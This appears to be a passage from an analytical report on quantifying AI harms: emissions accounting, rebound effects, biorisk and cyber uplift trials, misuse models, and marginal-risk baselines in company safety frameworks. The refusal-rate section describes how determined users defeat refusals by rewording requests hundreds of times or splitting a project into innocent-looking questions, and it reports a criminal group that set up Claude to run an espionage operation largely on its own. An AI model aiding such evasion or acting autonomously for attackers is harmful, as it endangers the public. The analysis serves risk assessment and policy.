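In *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*, Brander, Burrit and Christ (2019) propose that a company should first use an attributional account to decide which harms it is responsible for and to set targets. It should then use a consequential account to test each planned action.

Their example is a food company that buys wild fish caught by trawlers that damage the seabed. The company's attributional account includes this damage, so the company aims to halve it. Switching to farmed fish would cut the damage in its account to zero at little cost, but a consequential study finds that other buyers would take the wild fish and the trawlers would carry on as before. The company therefore works with the trawlers' owners to introduce less damaging gear.

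Weidema, Pizzol and colleagues (2019), in *Social responsibility is always consequential*, argue that the first step is optional. They hold that companies must answer for the consequences of their decisions and may also choose to take responsibility for the rest of their supply chain. Brander and colleagues, replying to an earlier version of this view, argue that nobody can list the consequences of every decision a company might take, so the company needs some other way to know where to start looking. That seems right in practice. A chatbot company that considered only the consequences of decisions already on its agenda might never ask about its harmful medical answers.

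### Average and marginal electricity

The choice between shares and changes also affects the carbon figure for electricity. Grid operators generally use the cheapest power stations first and add others as demand rises. The average emissions rate covers all the stations that are running, while the marginal rate covers only those that produce more to meet added demand.

Brander and colleagues illustrate the difference with four suppliers that meet a total demand of 45 units. Together they emit 315 kilograms of CO2e, an average of 7 per unit. The last supplier called on emits 10 per unit, so an extra unit of demand adds 10 kilograms. If every customer reported emissions at this marginal rate, the reports would add up to 450 kilograms, 135 more than the suppliers emitted.

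Suppose the invented chatbot runs on a grid that gets 80% of its power from sources with almost no emissions and 20% from gas at 450 grams per kilowatt-hour. The average rate is 90 grams. The chatbot's messages use 0.68 gigawatt-hours a week, so its share of the grid's weekly emissions is about 61 tonnes. But if gas-fired power stations meet all extra demand, the grid would emit about 306 tonnes less each week without the chatbot. The company should use the average rate, which gives the 61 tonnes, in an annual report that will be added to those of other customers. It should use the marginal rate, here 450 grams, to decide whether to move the work to another region.

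Buying clean power raises the same issue as buying farmed fish. In the example of the four suppliers, a customer who switches to the cleanest one changes nothing, because that supplier is already selling all it can and its old customers must buy elsewhere. A company that signs a contract with an existing hydroelectric dam may lower its own reported emissions without lowering anyone's actual emissions. A contract that gets a new wind farm built can lower actual emissions because it adds clean power to the supply.

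The marginal rate also depends on the period. An extra hour of computing tonight burns more fuel in an existing power station. A data centre that will run for 20 years affects which stations get built, and those could be gas turbines or solar farms. Experts have not settled which rate to use for which purpose. *Attributional and consequential LCA in the ILCD Handbook* (Ekvall, Azapagic and colleagues, 2016) found that the European Union's own guidance on life cycle assessment was inconsistent. Bashir and colleagues list the choice between average and marginal rates among the questions that need industry-wide agreement.

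### Rebound

When AI becomes more efficient, people may use more of it. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that this extra use cancels out. Suppose the invented company halves the energy its chatbot needs for each message, from 0.34 to 0.17 watt-hours. If use stayed at 2 billion messages a week, it would save 0.34 gigawatt-hours a week. If cheaper messages lead people to send 2.8 billion, it saves only about 0.2 gigawatt-hours, and the rebound is 40%. If they send 6 billion, energy use rises by half and the rebound is 200%.

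This calculation attributes all the growth to the lower cost. But suppose people would have sent 5 billion messages anyway, because the chatbot had become more useful. Without the improvement, those messages would have used 1.7 gigawatt-hours. The actual 6 billion use 1.02, so the improvement saves 0.68 gigawatt-hours, compared with the 0.85 it would have saved at 5 billion messages, and the rebound is 20%. The improvement prevented most of the increase in energy use, but an observer who saw only the before and after figures would conclude that it had backfired.

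The energy used by Google's median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, while the company's total electricity use reached a new high. These figures are consistent with either explanation. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how many prompts people would have sent to a less efficient Gemini.

### Harms that move elsewhere

In an attributional account, all 2,000 harmful answers the invented chatbot gives each week count as the company's, because its product wrote them. The consequential figure measures what a decision would change, so it depends on which decision the company is considering.

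If the company closes the chatbot, people go back to search results, forums and friends, which would give them 1,600 harmful answers, so closing it prevents 400 of the current 2,000. If all the harmful answers were medical and the chatbot starts refusing every medical question, the result is much the same, because the people it turns away will look in the same places. But if the company corrects half of the harmful answers, it prevents 1,000, because nobody has to look elsewhere. The company would therefore be wrong to cite 400 as the most it could prevent, since that figure only measures the effect of closing the chatbot.

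The 1,600 is an estimate for a hypothetical week, and subtraction magnifies any error in it. If the true baseline could be 25% higher or lower, it is between 1,200 and 2,000, so the chatbot adds between zero and 800 harmful answers.

Experiments can narrow this range. A company could launch a feature in some regions months before others, or study where users take their questions during an outage. Such tests work best for short-term effects. They cannot show what the internet would be like if chatbots had never existed, what people would have posted on forums, or which doctors they would have called.

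## How much harm does AI help add when people misuse it?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an AI system helps someone do harm, such as committing fraud or planning an attack. They usually measure it by comparing people who use the system with similar people who have only the internet.

Uplift is not itself an amount of harm. To get from one to the other, an analyst needs four numbers:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

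*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this breakdown to cybercrime. In one scenario, criminal groups hold small companies' data to ransom. The paper estimates that, without AI, 10 groups of a certain skill level each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. That comes to 128 successful attacks and $102 million in damage a year.

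AI could increase the damage from misuse in four ways: more people might try, each might try more often, more attempts might succeed, or each success might do more damage. Because these factors multiply, raising each by 50% would make the total damage about five times as high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1).

### Ratios and differences

Researchers can state uplift as a ratio or as a difference. As with any relative risk, readers can infer very little about the amount of harm from the ratio alone. Suppose criminals attempt some crime 1,000 times a year. If AI doubles their chance of success from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, it adds one success every thousand years. If it doubles the chance from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10, it adds 100 successes every year.

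The first doubling is negligible for burglary or fraud, but not for an attack that could kill a million people. One more such attack every thousand years would add an average of 1,000 deaths a year. This is why AI companies put so much effort into guarding against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) places these weapons among low-probability, high-impact scenarios.

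The number of people matters as much. Suppose that two kinds of criminal use the invented chatbot.

| | Petty fraudsters | Skilled groups |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10,000 | 5 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 50 | 20 |
| Chance of success without the chatbot | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of success with it | 1.2% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Damage the chatbot adds per year | $1 million | $500,000 |

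The chatbot triples the skilled groups' chance of success and raises the fraudsters' chance by only a fifth, but it adds twice as much damage through the fraudsters. If each success by a skilled group did $1 million of damage instead of $50,000, the chatbot would add $10 million of damage through the skilled groups, more than it adds through the fraudsters.

Cybercrime costs so much that even a small proportional increase from AI would matter a great deal. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a 2026 report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, calculates that if cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, a 20% increase due to AI would add $100 billion. It also concludes that nobody could detect such an increase directly, because victims underreport cybercrime and definitions of it keep changing.

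A ratio is also undefined when the baseline is zero, for example when nobody completes a task without AI and two people complete it with AI. This may be the most worrying kind of result.

### Trials, experts and benchmarks

Researchers measure uplift in three main ways. In a randomised trial, they give one group an AI system and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare the results. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model for days and judge how much it would help an attacker. In benchmarking, researchers test the model by itself on a fixed set of questions or tasks and use its score as a proxy for uplift, assuming that a more knowledgeable model is a more useful assistant.

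Anthropic used all three in its May 2025 assessment of two new models, Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and the results did not always agree. On 33 questions about biological weapons, each model beat human experts on 17, slightly fewer than an older Claude did. In a trial with people, Opus 4 gave much more help than Sonnet 4. On a virology test, experts averaged 22.1%, but the older Claude had already scored higher, so the test could no longer show that a new model was safe.

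Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days red-teaming Opus 4. They reported that it substantially increased risk at some steps towards a weapon, but made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Expert judgement like this can cover far more than a test score. But it has no control group, and experts are poor substitutes for novices because they ask better questions and notice mistakes that a novice would follow.

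Trials come closest to measuring uplift itself, but they are slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers that July and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

### The trial behind Anthropic's stricter safeguards

In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards, so that refusals would not hide the information the model could provide. Deloitte graded the plans.

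| Group | Average score | Ratio to control | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 17 points |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 38 points |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but so close that Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous level of help. It released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than Sonnet 4 needed, including automatic filters for a narrow class of weapons-related requests.

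The caution was reasonable because groups this small leave the ratio very uncertain. At the extremes of both margins, the Opus 4 ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). Both of Anthropic's limits fall within that range.

The trial also could not have reached the upper limit of 5. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone who had Claude would have given a ratio of only 4. If the control group had scored 50%, the ratio could not have exceeded 2, and any model would have come in under the lower limit. Whether the ratio can reach a fixed limit therefore depends on how hard the task is for people without AI.

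The scores also don't measure the chance of success. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, with or without Claude, so in one sense nobody succeeded. How much a better score improves the chance of success depends on how the steps combine. If a project has ten steps that must all go right, and the probability of getting each one right equals the average score, then a person scoring 25% completes the project about once in a million attempts. At 63%, the person succeeds about once in 100, so a score 2.5 times higher makes success about 10,000 times more likely. But if people always get one step wrong, the chance stays at zero however good the rest of the plan is. Anthropic says it does not know how uplift in such a test carries over to the real world, and it relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

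Earlier evidence pointed to less uplift. A 2023 experiment with a similar design, cited by Anthropic, found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without AI. Anthropic's own 2024 pilot study in a real laboratory also found no uplift, but it had only eight participants, and those without Claude did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks.

### Novices in a laboratory

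Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether AI helps with practical work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them to work in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that represent the skills needed to make a virus. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use AI systems.

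The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with every AI tool blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. The first group could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

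| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all the data | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row is the main result, which Hong and colleagues had named in advance, and it shows no uplift. But it rules out very little because it rests on nine people. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

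The difference in the second row narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (80% against 63%) and significant. If the 13.5-point gap in the full sample is real, it means one more success for about every seven people who had AI.

Hong and colleagues chose the analysis in the third row after seeing how few people had finished. It combines results from all five tasks and gives an 86% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind. The AI group also got further through the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit and make a huge one on a typical task unlikely.

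Models that beat experts on written tests helped so little partly because the tests leave out hands-on skill, a gap for which Hong and colleagues cite Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Another reason is that novices could not tell when the models were wrong. In one task, participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. By the end, participants with AI thought it was less useful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

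The trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants practised the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The success rates in both groups are therefore higher than they would be in a real project.

### The average participant and the most capable one

A trial measures what happens to the average participant, but the harm from misuse depends mostly on the few people who might succeed. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. Of these, 990 would fail with or without AI. The other 10 are capable and persistent, and AI raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 20%. The expected number of successful attacks then rises from 0.1 to 2, even though the average chance of success across all 1,000 people is still only 0.2%, up from 0.01%.

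A trial with 75 people in each group, drawn at random from those 1,000, would on average include less than one capable person per group, so it would almost certainly find no effect. Researchers could recruit only capable people, but they would have to know in advance who those people are.

Hong and colleagues looked for such differences in the cell-growing task, the only one that enough people completed. They found no sign that AI helped people more if they had higher reasoning scores or more experience with biology or AI. The people who used AI most did no better than those who used it least. This is some evidence against the idea that a few skilled users get far more out of the models. But all the participants were novices, and a trial of this size can detect only large differences between subgroups.

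A malicious user's motivation is harder to reproduce in a study. Some participants in the AI group barely used AI, and 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A person set on causing harm could practise for months and look for help from people as well as machines.

### What newer models can do

The models in both trials are now old, as several generations have been released since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn that their results are not an estimate of the worst case.

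*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives novices the same kinds of tests that developers normally give to models. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience worked on longer computer-based tasks. This design shows whether people can draw out a model's knowledge, which a benchmark alone cannot show. But only ten people answered the hundreds of questions, so their results are better evidence about those questions than about novices in general.

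Anthropic ran two further trials for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model from the first half of 2026. In the first, participants wrote virology protocols. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the results, participants averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the second trial, on a catastrophic scenario, the judges found no plan that was both greatly improved by AI help and likely to succeed.

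Users of Opus 4.6 made more errors than users of the model it replaced. The newer model may have been worse at this task, but a difference of about one error is more likely to be noise. The drop to 4.3 errors is larger and probably reflects a real improvement. However, comparing two models measures only progress between them. Measuring uplift also requires knowing how many errors people would make without either model.

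Benchmark scores kept rising too. On the virology test where experts average 22%, Opus 4.6 scored 48% and Mythos Preview 57%. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another summary from the same site, reports that experts who questioned the model gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, and none gave it the top rating. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, because it saves experts time, but not the higher one, because it lacks original scientific reasoning and is poor at judging what is feasible.

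The evidence for the newest models is thinner. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, criticises Anthropic for developing no new automated tests for the higher threshold since at least the end of May. It also estimates that in one biological design task, the human participants the model had to beat received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. If so, the test may have understated what the model can do.

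Anthropic has responded to the uncertainty partly by restricting who can use which versions of its models. Its *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the successor to Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted organisations. The deployment is a better unit of analysis for misuse than the model, because the same model can give an attacker very different amounts of help depending on which form the attacker can reach.

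### Putting numbers on cybercrime

Because no one can run a trial in which criminals attack real companies, Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate how AI would change each of the four factors. They followed the steps of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper, and built nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs tricking companies into paying false invoices to the most capable states conducting espionage.

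For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the four factors without AI. They broke the chance of success down by the steps of an attack, all of which have to succeed. They then chose two benchmarks to measure AI ability, Cybench (a set of 40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (a set of 40 real software flaws). For the scenario of ransom demands on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated what a factor would be if the attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers, and then answered again.

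Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them together. This produced a spread of possible damage for each of three cases: no AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a future AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

Having human experts assess one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts for the other eight scenarios. They tested this shortcut on the scenario the humans had assessed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

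In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest relative increase was for the amateur invoice fraud, because AI can already write convincing personal emails and research their targets. For ransom demands on small companies, the simulated experts' answers give these totals:

| AI available to attackers | Most common result per year | Range containing 90% of results |
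|---|---|---|
| Best AI of October 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
| AI that solves both benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The most common result nearly doubles from one level to the next, but each range spans a factor of about 100 or more. The $102 million estimate without AI is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher, so their closeness doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The human experts expected far larger increases in total damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

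Murray and colleagues used the Shapley value to divide each increase among the four factors, and the largest contributor varied by scenario. It was never the number of attempts per attacker, because the simulated experts thought that more attacks would attract the police and require more equipment. A company could therefore measure perfectly how much AI raises an attack's chance of success and still miss the effect of thousands of new attackers.

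Damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransom demands on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would sometimes mislead or slow down people who were already skilled. But part of the fall is a statistical artifact, because the estimates without AI included a small chance of very high values, which raised the average, and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges that left those values out.

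### What the cyber models leave out

The models treat the four factors as independent and assume that defenders do not react. If AI doubled the ransom groups' success rate and the higher profits then attracted twice as many groups, damage would rise fourfold, to about $410 million. A model with independent factors would predict only a doubling. If companies then improved their defences enough to halve the success rate, damage would fall to twice its original level. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, predicts that AI will strengthen both attack and defence, but that the costs may favour attackers.

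A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online summary of the project, argued that such effects matter so much that it would be better to describe the AI to experts and ask them directly for the total damage. The project's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. They conceded that they do not know whether better individual answers still produce a better total when the model multiplies them together. They have not yet checked their results against real incidents.

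Whether the breakdown is useful depends on the purpose. A security team needs it to decide which step of an attack to defend. For someone who wants only the total, it adds assumptions that the experts might not share. Murray and colleagues also advise against basing decisions on their own exact numbers for now.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from July 2026, took the direct approach for one kind of threat. It asked experts about AI that could help attackers create self-spreading destructive programs. When the experts assumed this ability was widely available, their median estimate of expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year, and the estimated chance of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

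AI has also improved since Murray and colleagues set their "best AI" level. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures the longest hacking tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length doubles every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months three months earlier. At the faster rate, the length would have grown about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026, and newer models have since exceeded that rate.

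An eightfold rise in task length does not mean eight times the harm. AISI notes that its tasks cover only some of the skills that real attacks require. But it also limits how much text a model may process per task, to keep results comparable over time, and this understates what the best models can do.

### Counting banned accounts

Company reports on misuse show how criminals use AI. One of the most detailed, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

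This is evidence that the misuse Anthropic catches is becoming more serious, but it doesn't measure uplift or harm. The score includes potential impact, so an account can score highly without having hurt anyone. It also doesn't show what the same people would have done without Claude. If experienced criminals who used to write their own tools switched to AI, the share of high scores would rise even if they attacked no more victims than before. Guru and colleagues also note that better detection may explain part of the increase. Finally, Anthropic banned more than these 832 accounts for such activity, but the analysis includes only those whose behaviour it could describe in enough detail.

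Of the four factors, the report covers only the number of actors, which it measures indirectly by counting banned accounts. One group can open many accounts, and the most careful actors may never lose theirs. The report has no figures for attempts per actor, the share of attempts that succeeded or victims' losses, so it cannot be used to confirm or refute the estimates of Murray and colleagues.

The report does show well how people divide their use of AI between the stages of an attack. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malicious software, mostly in preparation for an attack, while only 54 of the 832 used it to move through a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for all accounts.

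A count of accounts also gives the same weight to a clumsy beginner and to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. That group broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 attack techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. It stood out because it had set up Claude to carry out much of the operation without waiting for instructions. It makes up about 0.1% of a table of 832 accounts, but it may well have done more harm than most of the others combined.

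### Why refusal rates say little about misuse

Companies often report the share of harmful requests their models refuse. This per-query rate is useful for measuring harms that grow with the number of answers, such as insults or mass-produced scam messages. If a model goes from answering 2% of requests for scam messages to 1%, it may well write half as many.

For an attack that needs only one good answer, the average request matters much less than the most determined person. Suppose the invented chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with a serious crime. Someone who rewords the request 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt is independent. If the company raises the refusal rate to 99.9%, that chance falls to 26%, but the same person can get back to 95% with 3,000 attempts. In practice, attempts are not independent. Some requests never get through, while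 a wording that works once may work every time, and people share such wordings.

A refusal rate also doesn't measure how useful the answers are. A model that answers every question with facts from an encyclopaedia has a refusal rate of zero but gives almost no uplift. Another model might refuse 99.9% of openly harmful requests but give expert help to someone who splits a project into questions that each look innocent. The refusal rate would not reflect that help, because none of the questions would count as a harmful request.

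Safeguards can still reduce harm by making misuse slower, more expensive and easier to detect. A company that bans accounts after ten suspicious requests would stop the person in the example from making 300 attempts, unless they keep opening new accounts. The relevant measures are how many people who want to cause harm get the help they need, and how much time and skill that takes.

Neither the trials nor the cyber models measure how much safeguards reduce the harm. The trials used models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, and Murray and colleagues assumed that every attacker had full access, because determined people could still get around the protections on leading models. They suggest adding a fifth factor, the chance that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. In the ransom example where AI raises all four factors by 50%, it adds about $410 million of damage a year. If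 only a quarter of the groups could get past the safeguards, a simple estimate would be about $100 million. The true figure would probably be higher, because the groups that get past the safeguards are likely to be the most capable.

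## Marginal compared with what?

Most of the trials in the previous section compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. That comparison becomes less realistic every year, because a criminal can now try a dozen other chatbots if one refuses. Several AI companies have therefore said they may compare a new model with what their rivals already offer. The same release can look like a serious danger or almost no change, depending on the baseline.

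### How marginal risk entered AI policy

The idea entered AI policy through a dispute about open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall such a model or stop people from removing its safeguards. In 2023, researchers who wanted restrictions pointed out that some open models would answer questions about dangerous pathogens. Their opponents replied that a search engine would answer many of the same questions and that nobody was proposing to restrict search engines.

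*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing how much risk open models add. Anyone who claims that open models create a risk should first describe the threat, such as fraud with cloned voices. They should then establish how large the risk is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, they should present evidence of what the models add, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. When the researchers applied this procedure to published studies of misuse, they found too little evidence to say how much open models added to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

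The US government reasoned in a similar way in July 2024. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, to study open models. The agency looked at the risks open models added beyond those of closed models and older technology. It advised the government to monitor them but not restrict them for now.

Measuring marginal risk appealed to people because it does not blame AI for what a search engine already offers. Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure than absolute risk, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Catastrophes are so rare that nobody can estimate their total probability well, but researchers can still compare two situations.

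However, the marginal-risk approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions. If nobody has done a good study, the marginal risk remains unproven and the release goes ahead. The risk could still be large, just as it could be after a small safety test that finds no failures.

### Four baselines for the same release

Suppose a company releases a new model, and criminals who use it carry out 220 successful attacks a year. The number they would have carried out without it depends on what else they are assumed to have. (All the numbers here are invented.)

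| Baseline | Attacks a year in the baseline | Attacks the new model adds | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 120 | How much has AI changed the risk? |
| The best AI of 2023 | 110 | 110 | How much has progress since 2023 changed it? |
| The company's previous model | 190 | 30 | How much more dangerous is this model than the last one? |
| The most dangerous rival model | 215 | 5 | What would change if the company held this model back? |

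Only the last row is directly relevant to whether to release the model, and only if the rival's model will stay available whatever the company does. A government deciding how much to spend on defending hospitals should use the first row, because the hospitals will face all 120 extra attacks.

A single document can use several baselines. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (current version, July 2026) sets out the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. One of its danger thresholds concerns models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological weapon. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Elsewhere, the policy compares Anthropic's models with those of its current competitors.

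Another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, shows how much can depend on such wording. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. Under the policy, the new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

Suppose AI used to improve by 10 units a year, and would now improve by only 4 without AI tools because the easy discoveries are gone. With the tools, it still improves by 10. The tools make progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but no faster than before, so the threshold isn't crossed. Anthropic made this explicit in the July version, reasoning that such a trend gives no strong grounds to expect acceleration, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process. The threshold is sensible for that purpose, but it would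 be a poor measure of how much AI contributes to research.

### How small steps add up

Chen and Alaga (2025) divide baselines into two types in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent in saying which type they used.

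Unlike a pre-AI baseline, a post-AI baseline moves, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If criminals carry out 100 attacks a year at the start and each release raises the latest level by 10%, there are 110 attacks a year after the first release, 161 after the fifth and 259 after the tenth. That is about 2.6 times the original number, although no single release added more than 10%.

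The steps also grow in absolute terms. The first release adds 10 attacks a year and the tenth adds almost 24, but both count as a 10% increase. Measured against a fixed pre-AI baseline, the tenth release would stand out because it would bring the total increase to 159%.

A company can also make each step look smaller by releasing more often. Twenty releases that each raise the risk by 4.9% increase it about as much as ten that each raise it by 10%. A limit on the increase per release therefore achieves little unless the number of releases is also limited, and a limit for each company achieves little if there are many companies. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, it rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

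According to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, the Frontier ModelForum, an industry body, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep". Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow, because by then many of the models contributing to that total may be open ones that nobody can withdraw.

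A pre-AI baseline also has problems. It is a poor guide to how much harm a single company could prevent, because criminals in 2026 have other models to use. It also gets harder to estimate as time passes. And the comparison should account for the AI tools that defenders such as hospitals and banks now have, as well as those of attackers. It therefore makes sense to report both figures, using the pre-AI one as a check on the total.

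### Companies that compare themselves with rivals

As of October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks describing how they would test and protect their most advanced models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

| Company | Date of framework | Role of other companies' models |
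|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a model with dangerous abilities and no comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
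| Meta | February 2025 | A model reaches the highest risk level only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

These clauses vary widely in strength. Amazon's may require little more than a comparison with a search engine. Meta's is close to the legal test of whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and it fails in the same way. If two models could each help someone carry out the same attack, neither is essential to it, so neither reaches the highest level.

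Anthropic broadened its clause. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed looser safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version dropped both limits, though the company promised to admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

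The requirement to stay more protective than a rival still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards nearly to the rival's level. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 90%. OpenAI could let its own fall to 91% and remain more protective, yet nine times as many dangerous requests would get through. The other conditions might rule this out, depending on how OpenAI judges the overall risk.

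Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why they wanted this option. Both argued that strict safeguards on one model do little good if an equally capable model without them is available. There is also a commercial reason, which none of the six frameworks mentions. Safeguards take time and money, and a company that keeps them while its rivals do not may lose customers.

Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They find an occasional parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many others already have may add little risk. But biologists do such work under strict regulation.

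The code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act appears to let companies compare themselves with open models when deciding how well to protect a model from theft. It is less clear whether they may do so when deciding how to stop a model from causing harm.

### Three things a company would have to show

A company that points to a rival to justify weaker safeguards has to show that the rival's model has passed the danger threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. According to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, the frameworks do not explain how companies would show any of this.

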